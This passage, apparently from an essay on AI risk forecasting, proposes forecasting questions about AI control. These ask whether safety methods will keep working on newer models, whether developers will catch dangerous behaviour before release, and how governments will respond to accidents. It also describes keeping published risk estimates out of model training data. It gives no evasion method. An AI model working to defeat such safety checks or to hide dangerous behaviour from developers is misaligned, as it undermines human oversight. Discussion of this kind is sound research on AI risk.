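Forecasts about control itself would be more useful. Researchers could ask in advance whether a particular safety method will still work on the next generation of models, whether developers will discover dangerous behaviour before release, and whether governments will respond to a serious accident within a year. These questions bear on the middle steps of Carlsmith's argument, where the two invented readers differ by 25 to 35 points, and hundreds of them could be settled within a decade. Collecting estimates from people who haven't seen each other's would also help. Kauk similarly suggests keeping published estimates out of AI models' training data and checking whether the models still produce an estimate of 10 percent.
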